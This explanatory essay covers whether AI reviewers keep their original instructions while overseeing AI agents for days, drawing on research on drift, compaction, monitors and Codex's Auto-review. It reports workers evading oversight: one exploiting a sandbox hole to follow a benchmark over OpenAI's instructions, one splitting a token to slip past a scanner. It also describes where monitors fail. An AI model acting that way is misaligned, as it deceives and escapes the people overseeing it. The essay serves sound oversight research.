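# Whether an AI reviewer keeps to its original instructions while it oversees another AI for days

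## What an AI reviewer is asked to do over a run of several days

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an AI agent as a language model that uses tools by itself in a loop. The agent edits a file or runs a command, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Companies now leave agents running for hours, days and sometimes weeks. Nobody can read everything an agent does in that time, so some companies have a second AI model check the first. This only helps if the second model applies the same standard late in the run as at the start and still answers to the people who set it.

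Suppose an AI agent spends ten days moving a company's billing system to a new database. A second AI reviews every change before it takes effect and accepts or rejects it. The two most important rules in its half-page of instructions are to reject any change that comes without a test (a small program that checks whether the change does what it should) and to refer any deletion of data to the project lead, a human engineer. On day one the agent submits new code for rounding invoices without a test, and the second AI rejects it. On day six the agent submits a change to the tax tables with the remark "tests to follow", and the second AI accepts it, although the project lead has not changed the rule.

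The *worker* is the agent that does the migration, and the *reviewer* is the AI that judges the worker's changes. The *principal* is the person or organisation that gave the reviewer its job and may change it, in this case the project lead. The reviewer's *mandate* is the half page of instructions on what to check, what standard to apply, and whom to report to.

Real mandates differ a good deal. An engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a reviewer for agents that build whole applications. The reviewer clicks through the running program as a user would, grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and fails it if any grade falls below a fixed threshold. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which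 decides only whether the worker may take a given action outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the worker otherwise runs freely. OpenAI also has a reviewer that looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. On the most closely watched traffic, it checks at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. The billing reviewer's mandate combines these types, with a test rule that protects quality and a deletion rule that guards against irreversible harm.

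### Context windows, compaction and fresh starts

The *context window* is the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) worked with models whose windows hold between 400,000 and a million tokens. A single run of the benchmarks they used takes hours and can produce several hundred thousand tokens. A reviewer that reads ten days of code changes, test results and explanations will fill its context window, probably many times.

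The usual way to keep an agent working as its context window fills is *compaction*. When the window is nearly full, commonly at 90 to 95 per cent, the harness (the software that runs the model in its loop) has the model summarise the work so far, discards the full text, and lets the same agent continue from the summary. In a *fresh start*, which Anthropic's post on building applications calls a context reset, an agent begins again with an empty window and a written handover. According to the post, compaction preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean slate. A reset does, but the handover must hold enough for the next agent to pick up the work.

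How much of its instructions a reviewer retains depends largely on which text is kept verbatim rather than summarized. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work across compactions, keeps the original task prompt word for word, along with the run's latest step. In Salle and colleagues' set-up, the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before everything else) stays, but the user's first message does not, and a rule in that message survives only if the summary repeats it. So if the project lead put the two billing rules into the system prompt, the reviewer still has them verbatim on day six, but if the lead typed them as an opening message, the reviewer may have only a paraphrase or nothing at all.

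In one programming task in the study by Salle and colleagues, which opened with three rules against cheating, the first compaction dropped about one rule on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real coding sessions, compaction lost instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. These results come from workers on runs that lasted hours, but a reviewer's mandate consists almost entirely of the kind of instruction that was lost more often. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the losses accumulate because in Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and other deployed agents, each compaction works on the output of the previous one, so it can discard more but cannot restore anything. An agent can recover a lost rule only from another source, such as a file it can reread.

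A larger context window would delay compaction but wouldn't ensure that the reviewer keeps to its original instructions. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish three properties that are often confused: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can attend to at once, and whether the system retains information between steps or sessions. The billing review takes hundreds of separate decisions whatever the window size, and a reviewer could see every earlier verdict and still judge the next change differently.

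### The same standard, the same scope, the same principal

*Mandate fidelity* is the degree to which a reviewer's decisions late in a run still follow its mandate. This is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. The most common term in the research literature is *goal drift*, which *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Related terms are *instruction drift* and *persona drift*; *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses the latter to mean a model's progressive departure from its assigned role. Most of this work is about models that do a task or hold a conversation. A reviewer's job is different, and it helps to split fidelity into three parts.

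A faithful reviewer applies the same standard throughout the run, so a change that would have failed on day one for lacking a test also fails on day six. It also keeps to the same scope. It checks every change, without starting to skip configuration files because the first forty were harmless, and it doesn't begin to redesign the worker's code. Finally, it answers to the same principal. If the worker wants to delete an old customer table, the reviewer asks the project lead and waits for an answer, even if the worker says the lead would surely agree.

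A reviewer can keep to one instruction while drifting from another. It might, for example, demand tests as strictly as ever but begin to take the worker's word on deletions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar failure in a worker. OpenAI had told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox to do so. Its work on the benchmark was good, so a check on quality alone would have missed that it had put the benchmark's instructions ahead of OpenAI's.

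### Drift and its lookalikes

*Drift* is a change in behaviour during a run that departs from the instructions and that no principal authorised. It does not necessarily keep growing, and *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that it levelled off in conversations. Three things other than drift can lead the reviewer to accept the same change on day six.

The reviewer may have been poor from the first day. Anthropic's post describes early runs in which the reviewer found real faults, then talked itself into believing they were minor, and approved the work. Claude did this "out of the box", before any long run could have changed its behaviour, but somebody who joined the billing project on day six and saw it would naturally suspect drift.

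The reviewer may also have made a random error. A model's output is partly random, so the same reviewer can give different verdicts on the same change, and one untested change approved on day six is little evidence of a trend. To distinguish a random error from a trend, someone has to give the reviewer comparable cases early and late in the run. One way is to use *planted cases*, which are test items with known right answers placed among the reviewer's ordinary work.

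Alternatively, the principal may have changed the rule. Suppose the project lead wrote on day five that changes to the tax tables could go in if tests followed within 24 hours. This is an *authorised revision*, a change to the mandate that the principal made or approved. The reviewer was then right to accept the tax-table change, and rejecting it would have been a lapse.

With invented figures, the four cases look like this:

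| Case | Share of untested changes the reviewer accepts, day one | Same share, day six | Did the lead change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor baseline | 30% | 30% | No |
| Random error | 2% | 2% | No |
| Authorised revision | 2% | 30% | Yes |
| Drift | 2% | 30% | No |

Without the day-one figure, a reviewer that performed poorly from the start looks like one that has drifted from its instructions. An authorised change to the instructions is harder to spot, because it produces the same verdicts as drift. Only a record of the instructions, including who changed them and when, can distinguish the two.

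Even that record is sometimes open to argument. In Anthropic's set-up, the worker and the reviewer negotiated before each stretch of work until they agreed on what "done" would mean. The engineer who built the system wanted this because the specification was deliberately loose. If the billing lead had granted the same freedom, "tests to follow" might be a legitimate agreement. The lead did not, so the worker and reviewer have in effect changed the mandate themselves. The engineer's own changes to the reviewer were much more clearly authorised. Over several rounds, the engineer read the reviewer's logs, found verdicts the engineer disagreed with, and rewrote its prompt.

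The same post contains a rare remark about drift in a reviewer. The engineer writes that scored examples in the prompt reduced "score drift across iterations" in a design task with runs of up to four hours. The engineer gives no measurement of the reduction, and the runs were far shorter than ten days.

### Routes by which a reviewer could change

At least five routes lead from the rejection on day one to the acceptance on day six:

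- Accumulated context: as the window fills with code, test output and old verdicts, the model recalls any given part of it less accurately, an effect that Anthropic calls "context rot", and the mandate is one such part.
- A summarised mandate: compaction turns "reject any change without a test" into something like "check that tests are in hand", or leaves the rule out.
- Contact with the worker: the reviewer reads the worker's reasoning for days, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models which withstand direct pressure often adopt the drift when they continue from the context of a weaker agent that has drifted.
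- Notes it writes to itself: on day four the reviewer records in its notes file that "this team adds tests later", and on day five it reads the line back as settled policy.
- A change of the underlying model: the company swaps in a newer model under the same instructions, and behaviour shifts, much as Anthropic's workers needed fresh starts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up early as its window filled, and no longer needed them with Opus 4.5.

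Blocking one route can leave another open. A fresh start empties the context window, but the notes may carry over in the handover. A verbatim copy of the mandate protects against a bad summary but not against ten days of the worker's explanations. It is also not always clear which route is responsible. OpenAI found, again in workers rather than reviewers, that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs and that training them for this kept them aligned for longer. Its account does not separate the effect of a crowded window from that of a lossy summary.

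### How long the runs are, and how much of them people read

In July 2026 OpenAI wrote of models whose actions may unfold "over hours, days, or even weeks". Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports runs of close to a week and of more than three weeks at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. These are running times, which are easy to confuse with an agent's *time horizon*. Chen and colleagues explain time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a person would need for it, that the agent can complete at a fixed rate of success. It does not measure how many days a reviewer has been running.

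AI agents do more work than people can review. AINews reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents, built on GPT-5.4, reviews tens of millions of runs. Asking people to approve actions one at a time does not solve the problem either. Trębacz and colleagues (April 2026) give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 of which would each have stopped the work to wait for a person. They also report that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they are tired, lack expertise, or both.

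The complaint is similar outside the AI laboratories. In TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?* (December 2026), an executive at the software vendor Gearset argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing it. The executive may have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but cites research by Sonar in which 38 per cent of developers said AI-generated code takes more effort to review than code by human colleagues.

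Hiring more people to watch would not necessarily help. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that extended use of automated systems weakens the skills that oversight requires.

### Four ways to arrange the review

Designers disagree about how to keep a reviewer to its original instructions. Some would train a single reviewer for the role and keep it for all ten days, because only it would have seen the whole migration. Others would use short-lived reviewers with one narrow job each, such as a new one for every billing change that checks only whether the change has a test. A third approach adds an *upper reviewer*, an AI that checks another reviewer's judgements. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a model-based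 reviewer is followed by an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and then a human response. A fourth approach leaves the final say to people and to records that no model can rewrite, so the old customer table stays in place until the project lead has answered.

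## Keep one reviewer for the whole run and train it for the role

The best reason to keep one reviewer for all ten days is that some failures don't show up in any single change. The billing migration can fail this way even if the reviewer applies both of its rules correctly every time.

On day two the worker adds a nightly job that moves unused tables into an archive, from which anyone can restore them. On day four it cuts the archive's storage period to three days to save money. This deletes nothing at the time because the archive is still empty. On day five it switches the billing program from the old customer table to the new one. All three changes come with tests. That night the job archives the old table because nothing uses it any more, and three days later the archive permanently deletes it. The reviewer never consults the project lead because none of the three changes contains a deletion.

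A reviewer that looked at each change separately would have had good reason to accept all three. On day five, a reviewer that could still see the changes from days two and four could have worked out where they were heading and asked the lead about it. A reviewer that has followed the whole run can also draw on its reasons for accepting earlier changes and on what the lead has told it.

### Judging the sequence instead of the step

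OpenAI describes a real case of this kind in its July 2026 post on long-horizon models. A worker tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the backend of an evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works much like a password. The worker then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the whole string never reached the scanner. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner. This case is easier than the archive, since a reviewer could have caught it by reading one of those statements.

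OpenAI concluded that a reviewer should check whether each action is allowed and also consider "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" It built a monitor that reads the whole session as it grows and looks for signs that the worker is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

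To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the worker had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no rates, and the replayed workers may not always have repeated the original misconduct. Some of the misses were also more serious than "low severity" suggests. In one, the worker issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine if the command had not timed out.

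OpenAI has since tuned the system to interrupt people less often. Anyone who compared the monitor's early and late alerts would have to allow for this authorised revision.

The reviewer in the archive example needs a record of the sequence, but a new reviewer with the full record could connect the three changes just as well as one that had been there throughout. The case for keeping one reviewer therefore depends on the record being too long to hand over in full. Somebody must then choose what to pass on, and a reviewer that has followed the work seems well placed to do that.

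Compaction reduces this advantage, because a reviewer kept for the whole run has its context summarized too. The archive job was routine on day two, so a summary written on day three could easily leave it out. The reviewer would then know no more about the job on day five than a newcomer, unless it could search a full log and had a reason to.

### Training a supervisor to detect and correct drift

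A reviewer that sees the whole sequence must also be able to tell when the worker is going wrong. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model for this job in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. Their "steering agent" watches a worker and sends it short notes. They describe goal drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall task. In their example, a worker's first search identifies the actress it needs to answer a question, but the worker then runs three more searches on the same film instead of moving on.

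At each step the steering agent sees the question, the worker's full history of actions, the number of turns left, and the actions open to the worker. It first makes a quick judgement. The prompt asks whether the worker's next action will strongly influence the final outcome, and the software reads off how probable the model finds "yes" and "no" as answers. From these it calculates a priority $v$ between 0 and 1, which determines the probability $p$ of intervening:

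$$p = \sigma(\operatorname{logit}(v) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau))$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln(x/(1-x))$ turns a probability into log-odds, $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator sets. With a priority of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, the steering agent intervenes 80 per cent of the time. The operator can lower this to about 31 per cent, without retraining, by raising the threshold to 0.9.

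The quick judgement takes less than 0.3 seconds. If it triggers an intervention, the same model reasons for about 30 seconds and writes a note of one to three sentences. The worker sees the note for its next action only.

Shen and colleagues trained both abilities together with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs receive. The steering agent wrote four different notes at each of several intermediate points taken from earlier runs. The worker then finished the task twice after each note and twice with no note. They scored the final answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, and gave no reward if the worker had broken the required format.

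Suppose the worker scores 0.4 without a note, and 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 after the four notes. The notes changed the score by 0.2 on average, counting gains and losses alike. The quick judgement is trained to rank this point above points where notes made less difference. The average of all five scores is 0.48, so training, which leaves the worker unchanged, makes notes like the first two more likely and notes like the last two less likely.

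In the main experiment, the worker was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, which answered 6,125 questions from seven benchmarks by searching Wikipedia. The stronger Qwen3-8B steered it. Shen and colleagues compared steering with having Qwen3-8B write a plan before the worker started, and with having it verify the final answer, which it could reject up to three times. Without supervision, the worker's average F1 was 42.7.

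| Form of supervision | F1, prompted only | F1, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plan at the start | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| Verification at the end | 41.6 | 44.9 |
| Steering during the task | 44.5 | 49.4 |

The trained steering agent intervened slightly less than once per task. When Shen and colleagues had it intervene as often as possible, the gain over no supervision rose from 6.7 points to 17.1. The steering agent also improved workers from three other model families, by 5.9 to 15.8 points. It raised average accuracy from 16.8 to 23.8 per cent on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. On xBench-DeepSearch, a third-party search benchmark, the average did not change.

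These results are good evidence that training for the role adds something that a prompt does not. The training method also mattered. When Shen and colleagues trained the model only to imitate notes that had worked, it gained 1.4 points, less than the untrained version did.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from correcting drift. The steering agent was the stronger of the two models, and its instructions encouraged it to name the exact search the worker should run. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model doing part of the work through its notes.

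The reward is a more serious problem for a reviewer. Shen and colleagues rewarded the steering agent when the worker got the right answer, so the steering agent had no separate standard to uphold. The billing reviewer sometimes has to delay the migration. If a company rewarded it when the migration finished successfully, it might learn that letting an untested change through usually earns the reward.

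Another experiment used a team of five agents, including a verifier that checked what two searchers had found. Shen and colleagues describe how such a verifier can drift by becoming too strict. It prioritizes its own aim of accepting only answers beyond doubt over the team's task, and keeps rejecting answers that are good enough. The steering agent reviewed what the agents passed to one another and could attach a note or send the work back.

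When the untrained reviewer had to intervene at every handoff, F1 fell by 7.1 points and the average task grew from 9.2 agent turns to 24.1. After training, F1 rose by 5.3 points under the same arrangement, and the average task took 11.9 turns.

In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) built SupervisorAgent by prompting an existing model instead of training one. The supervisor steps in when simple rules detect an explicit error, repetitive or otherwise inefficient behaviour, or very long tool output. It can then approve what the worker is doing, give it a hint, replace the output with a cleaned-up version, or call another agent to check a fact. On GAIA, with GPT-4.1 as the model throughout, SupervisorAgent cut token use by about 30 per cent and left the success rate unchanged at 50.9 per cent.

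That saving is useful, and efficiency was a main aim for Lin and colleagues. But their rules would probably never have been triggered during the archive sequence, because none of the three changes raised an error, repeated an earlier step or produced an excessive amount of text. Shen and colleagues make a similar criticism, that SupervisorAgent deals with problems that are easy to fix, whereas drift builds up from actions that each look plausible.

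### Keeping the reviewer in character

A reviewer that can detect drift in a worker may still drift itself, and none of these three projects reports a test for that. In the main steering experiment, a task took about six worker turns and the steering agent's prompt contained no record of its earlier notes, so it had very little history that could have changed its behaviour. Lin and colleagues' main results cover the workers' success and token use. OpenAI's monitor comes closest to the billing case, because it had been watching long-running sessions for several weeks when OpenAI wrote its post. But OpenAI doesn't report whether the monitor would judge the same behaviour the same way early and late in a session.

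One way to keep a reviewer consistent is to adjust its internal state directly. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied the helpful "Assistant" persona that chat models normally adopt and how far conversations move them away from it. The study used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose internals are open to inspection.

Lu and colleagues measured the persona from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. Another model checked whether each answer was fully in character. They averaged the activations over the answers that passed for each role, then subtracted the average across these roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. This gave a direction in the space of activations,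 which they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how close the model is to its normal persona at a given moment.

Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant are near the Assistant end of the main axis along which roles vary, while bард and ghost are at the other end. A model acting as a reviewer therefore starts close to its default Assistant role.

Lu and colleagues then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed in the Assistant range during coding and writing help but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the change since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on what the user has just written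 than on where the model was before. In one conversation, a prompt cast a model as a broker of insider information, and practical questions later brought it back to the Assistant range.

To limit the movement, they set a floor on the model's position, a method they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - a \cdot \min(\langle h, a\rangle - c,\ 0)$$

In this formula $h$ is the activation, $a$ is the direction of the axis, $\langle h, a\rangle$ is the model's position along it, and $c$ is the floor. If $a$ has length one and the floor is 5, the formula adds 2 in the direction of the Assistant when the position is 3 and changes nothing when it is 7. Lu and colleagues applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get round the model's safety training fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on four tests of ability.

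This is partly reassuring for a billing reviewer. It works on bounded technical tasks, and messages of that kind kept the models in their normal persona. If a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, a long run need not push the reviewer steadily further from that persona. But Lu and colleagues did not test a reviewer overseeing another agent, and 15 turns is a tiny part of a ten-day run. None of their three models was at the frontier even in January 2026.

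The axis may also measure the wrong thing. A reviewer that accepts a change on the promise of "tests to follow" is polite, helpful and in character as an Assistant, so a floor on its position along the axis might do nothing to stop it. Capping could conceivably make a reviewer worse at its main job, which is to say no when a change doesn't meet the standard. When Lu and colleagues pushed models that had not yet had assistant training towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as friendly, kind and helpful.

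### Training the reviewer to defer to its principal

A reviewer also has to know whose instructions to follow. Developers can train for this by rewarding a model for following the principal when instructions conflict. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), a paper on persistent AI agents, cites work by Wallace and colleagues (2024) on training models to treat instructions differently depending on their level in the prompt. In the billing project, the lead's rules would be at the system level. The worker's remarks, such as "The lead would surely agree," would reach the reviewer only as material to judge, with no more authority than a comment in the code.

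The training doesn't always work. The same paper cites Geng and colleagues (2026) for the finding that models follow this ranking unreliably when certain constraints conflict. It also examines an agent whose persona was no longer in the system-level instructions but was still in the conversation. A reviewer trained to give special weight to system-level text benefits from that training only while its mandate stays there.

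The reviewer must also accept authorised revisions to its instructions, such as a 24-hour allowance for tax-table tests. But a reviewer that readily accepts updates might believe a worker who merely claims that the lead has changed a rule. So it has to learn to check where an update came from, which it can do only if the harness reliably labels the source of each message.

OpenAI's success in training workers to remember instructions on long runs is the best evidence that such training would last, but its post doesn't mention similar training for the monitor.

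### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prefer a reviewer with no goals, their proposed "Scientist AI", which estimates how likely statements are to be true. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and the system would block the action if the risk was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch, and recommends adding other, partly independent checks to such a predictor's assessment.

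Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their training data separates facts from claims. If a worker wrote "Tests to follow", the data would record "the worker wrote that tests would follow", which is true whether or not the tests arrive. The predictor separately estimates the probability that they will. Such a predictor should be harder to persuade with confident explanations, because it treats an explanation as evidence about the worker as well as about the code.

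Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens as a result of its predictions. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, trained their steering agent on how its notes affected the final result. Bengio and his co-authors worry that a model trained on outcomes will learn to steer events towards ends its designers never specified, but Shen and colleagues found that this kind of training made their agent effective. A company that wants a dependable overseer would have to choose between the two methods.

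The guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of holding back. Suppose the predictor estimates a 5 per cent chance of losing customer records if the billing program switches tables today and a 1 per cent chance if it waits. In log-odds these are about −2.9 and −4.6, a difference of roughly 1.7. If the principal has limited the difference to 1, the system withholds its approval and takes a safe action instead, such as asking the lead.

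The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training data about equally well, before training has favoured any of them. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the factor by which training could increase that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies the share by 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues have not measured either number, but they argue that both should be small, mainly because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many queries and nothing in training rewards it for doing so.

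The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or attempts to manipulate the predictor through its input. These are probably the more pressing worries for the billing reviewer. The proposal is also still theoretical. The paper lists requirements for the step that turns raw text into labelled facts and claims, but it doesn't give a finished algorithm, so there is no ten-day run to examine.

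In theory, though, the predictor avoids drift in an unusually simple way. In the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, it starts as a "fresh instance" for every query and keeps no memory of earlier ones, so the same question with the same information gets the same answer on day six as on day one. The researchers insist on this for safety, because they think persistent memory could help a hidden goal develop.

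But this gives up what a lasting reviewer was supposed to provide. The predictor can detect the danger to the old customer table only if the query on day five mentions the archive job from day two and the shorter storage period from day four. Some other program or agent has to know that those two changes matter and include them in the query.

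## Use short-lived reviewers with one narrow job

An ordinary language model can also start afresh for each decision, so that the history of the run cannot affect its judgement. In the billing migration, the company could start a new reviewer for every change and give it only the rule about tests, the change and the test results. On day six, the reviewer of the tax-table change would have no record that the worker had been reliable all week or had kept earlier promises to add tests. Its input would show only that the rule requires a test and the change lacks one. The reviewer could still reach the wrong verdict, but this would be no more likely than on day one.

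Such a reviewer is also easier to test. Before the migration starts, the project lead could run it on a few hundred old changes and count its mistakes. Every later decision starts from the same state as those trials, so the results should still hold on day six if the changes are similar. Trials on day one are weaker evidence about a reviewer that runs for ten days, because its context will contain a lot of new material by day six.

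But short-lived reviewers will probably miss failures that build up slowly, such as the loss of the old customer table.

### How Auto-review decides

Auto-review, which OpenAI released for Codex in April 2026, is a well-documented example of a reviewer with one narrow job. Before then, Codex users either approved actions outside the sandbox themselves or gave the worker full access. Trębacz and colleagues write that constant requests for approval drove people towards full access or very broad permissions. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets a worker do almost anything.

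OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says a review is triggered when the worker tries to run a command with wider permissions, open a network connection that the sandbox blocks, edit a file outside the permitted folders, use an outside tool that needs approval, or visit a new website. Anything the sandbox already allows goes ahead without review. In the billing project, a change to the rounding code in the project folder would not trigger Auto-review, but a command that connected to the live customer database probably would.

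For each request, a separate reviewer agent receives a compact transcript of the session and the exact action the worker proposes. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the worker's visible updates, and relevant commands and their results, but not the worker's hidden reasoning. The reviewer considers what the user wants, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely impact. It should refuse actions that could cause serious or irreversible harm, such as sending private data to an untrusted destination, though it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

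The prompt for Codex's reviewer, which is named "Guardian" in the code, appears in a code change called *Add guardian follow-up reminder (#15262)*. The prompt instructs the reviewer to treat the transcript and the proposed action as untrusted evidence, not as instructions to follow. The billing reviewer needs to make the same distinction when the worker remarks that the lead would surely agree.

Trębacz and colleagues argue for using a second agent because training has optimized the worker to finish the user's task, so the worker may treat a request for approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead.

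When the reviewer refuses an action, the worker receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to seek the same outcome another way. The worker may continue with a materially safer alternative, but otherwise it must stop and ask the user. The software also counts refusals and interrupts the worker's turn after three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

The user can overrule a refusal, but only for that exact action and one retry. Codex then adds a marker with developer-level authority to the reviewer's input. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of decision. A worker would not produce this marker by writing "the lead has approved this".

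### What OpenAI measured

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 requests in their snapshot of 10,000 actions and refused the other 7. After four of the refusals the worker found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Overall, sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

They also tested the reviewer on its own, mostly with synthetic cases:

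| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox, March 2026 | Approved 99.1% |
| Synthetic cases of overeager workers | Refused 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three types of attack | Refused 99.3% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | Refused at least one action in 96.1% |

An overeager worker goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by moving data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. Auto-review let through about one in ten such cases. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the worker reads. The 99.3 per cent figure covers attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. It fell to 90.2 per cent when Trębacz and colleagues included every category, including destructive deletions and data tampering. They explain that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often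 agreed. But the lower figure is more relevant to a billing reviewer with a rule on deletions.

In OpenAI's comparison, Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of the requests that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks such requests, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer keeps to its instructions. Users sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand, and a reviewer that approved everything would score 100 per cent.

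Trębacz and colleagues report that red-teaming, a deliberate search for weaknesses by people and AI systems, found cases in which Auto-review was misled into approving commands without the user's consent. Auto-review also sees only requests to leave the sandbox. A worker that hid its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues therefore recommend using other kinds of monitoring alongside Auto-review, and don't expect this type of system ever to give firm guarantees.

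### Why Auto-review began to remember

Auto-review still has one narrow job, but it no longer gets a new session for each decision. OpenAI's engineers began reusing one reviewer session for several approvals on 16 March 2026, before the public release, because starting a new one each time was slow. They still cleared the session's history before each review "so prior guardian decisions do not leak into later approvals", according to a note reproduced in Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*.

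The engineers later stopped clearing the reviewer's history. The session already kept earlier reviews when *Add guardian follow-up reminder (#15262)* added a reminder before each new decision. The reminder begins, "Use prior reviews as context, not binding precedent." The blog post *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI began sending only the new part of the worker's transcript for each follow-up, instead of the whole transcript. *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026), on the same blog, reports that the reviewer's history has survived compaction and restarts since September. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that OpenAI extended the reuse of this history again in November.

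Saving time and tokens was one reason for these changes, but memory also has a safety benefit. As *Codex CLI v0.153.0* points out, a reviewer that loses its history may reconsider an action it has already refused. Suppose a reviewer refuses a harmful request with probability 0.903, the rate in OpenAI's test of overeager workers, and the worker makes the request three times before the software interrupts it. If each verdict were independent, the chance of at least one approval would be

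$$1 - 0.903^3 \approx 0.26$$

compared with about 0.10 for a single attempt. The real figure is probably lower, because the same model will often give the same verdict on the same request. But a reviewer with no memory does give a persistent worker extra chances.

A reviewer that keeps a history of its refusals also keeps its approvals, about a hundred for every refusal at the rates in OpenAI's snapshot. The reminder is supposed to stop those approvals from becoming precedents, but neither OpenAI nor the blog posts report a test of whether it does. A more cautious design might store the memory outside the model. Codex already keeps a list of up to ten recent refusals for the user, and the software could attach such a list to each new reviewer's input. That would give the reviewer its predecessors' recent refusals without hundreds of earlier verdicts.

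### Does a fresh session improve the review?

In a small experiment, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in fresh sessions with reviews in the session that had produced the work. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 30 short pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed every piece under four conditions. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors the reviewer found.

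| Type of review | What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished piece only | 28.6% |
| Fresh session with the task | The finished piece and the original prompt | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | Everything that led to the piece | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | All of that plus the first review | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session scored higher than a second review in the same session as the first. The second review also did worse than a single review on both parts of the score. Only 21 per cent of the errors it reported were real, compared with about 26 per cent for the single review, and it found about 23 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 28 per cent. The fresh-session review and the second review also differed in language, which may explain part of the gap between them.

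The first version of Song's paper reported that the fresh session also beat a single review in the same session, but this advantage came from the first of three runs. Song later excluded one same-session run because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Without that run, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

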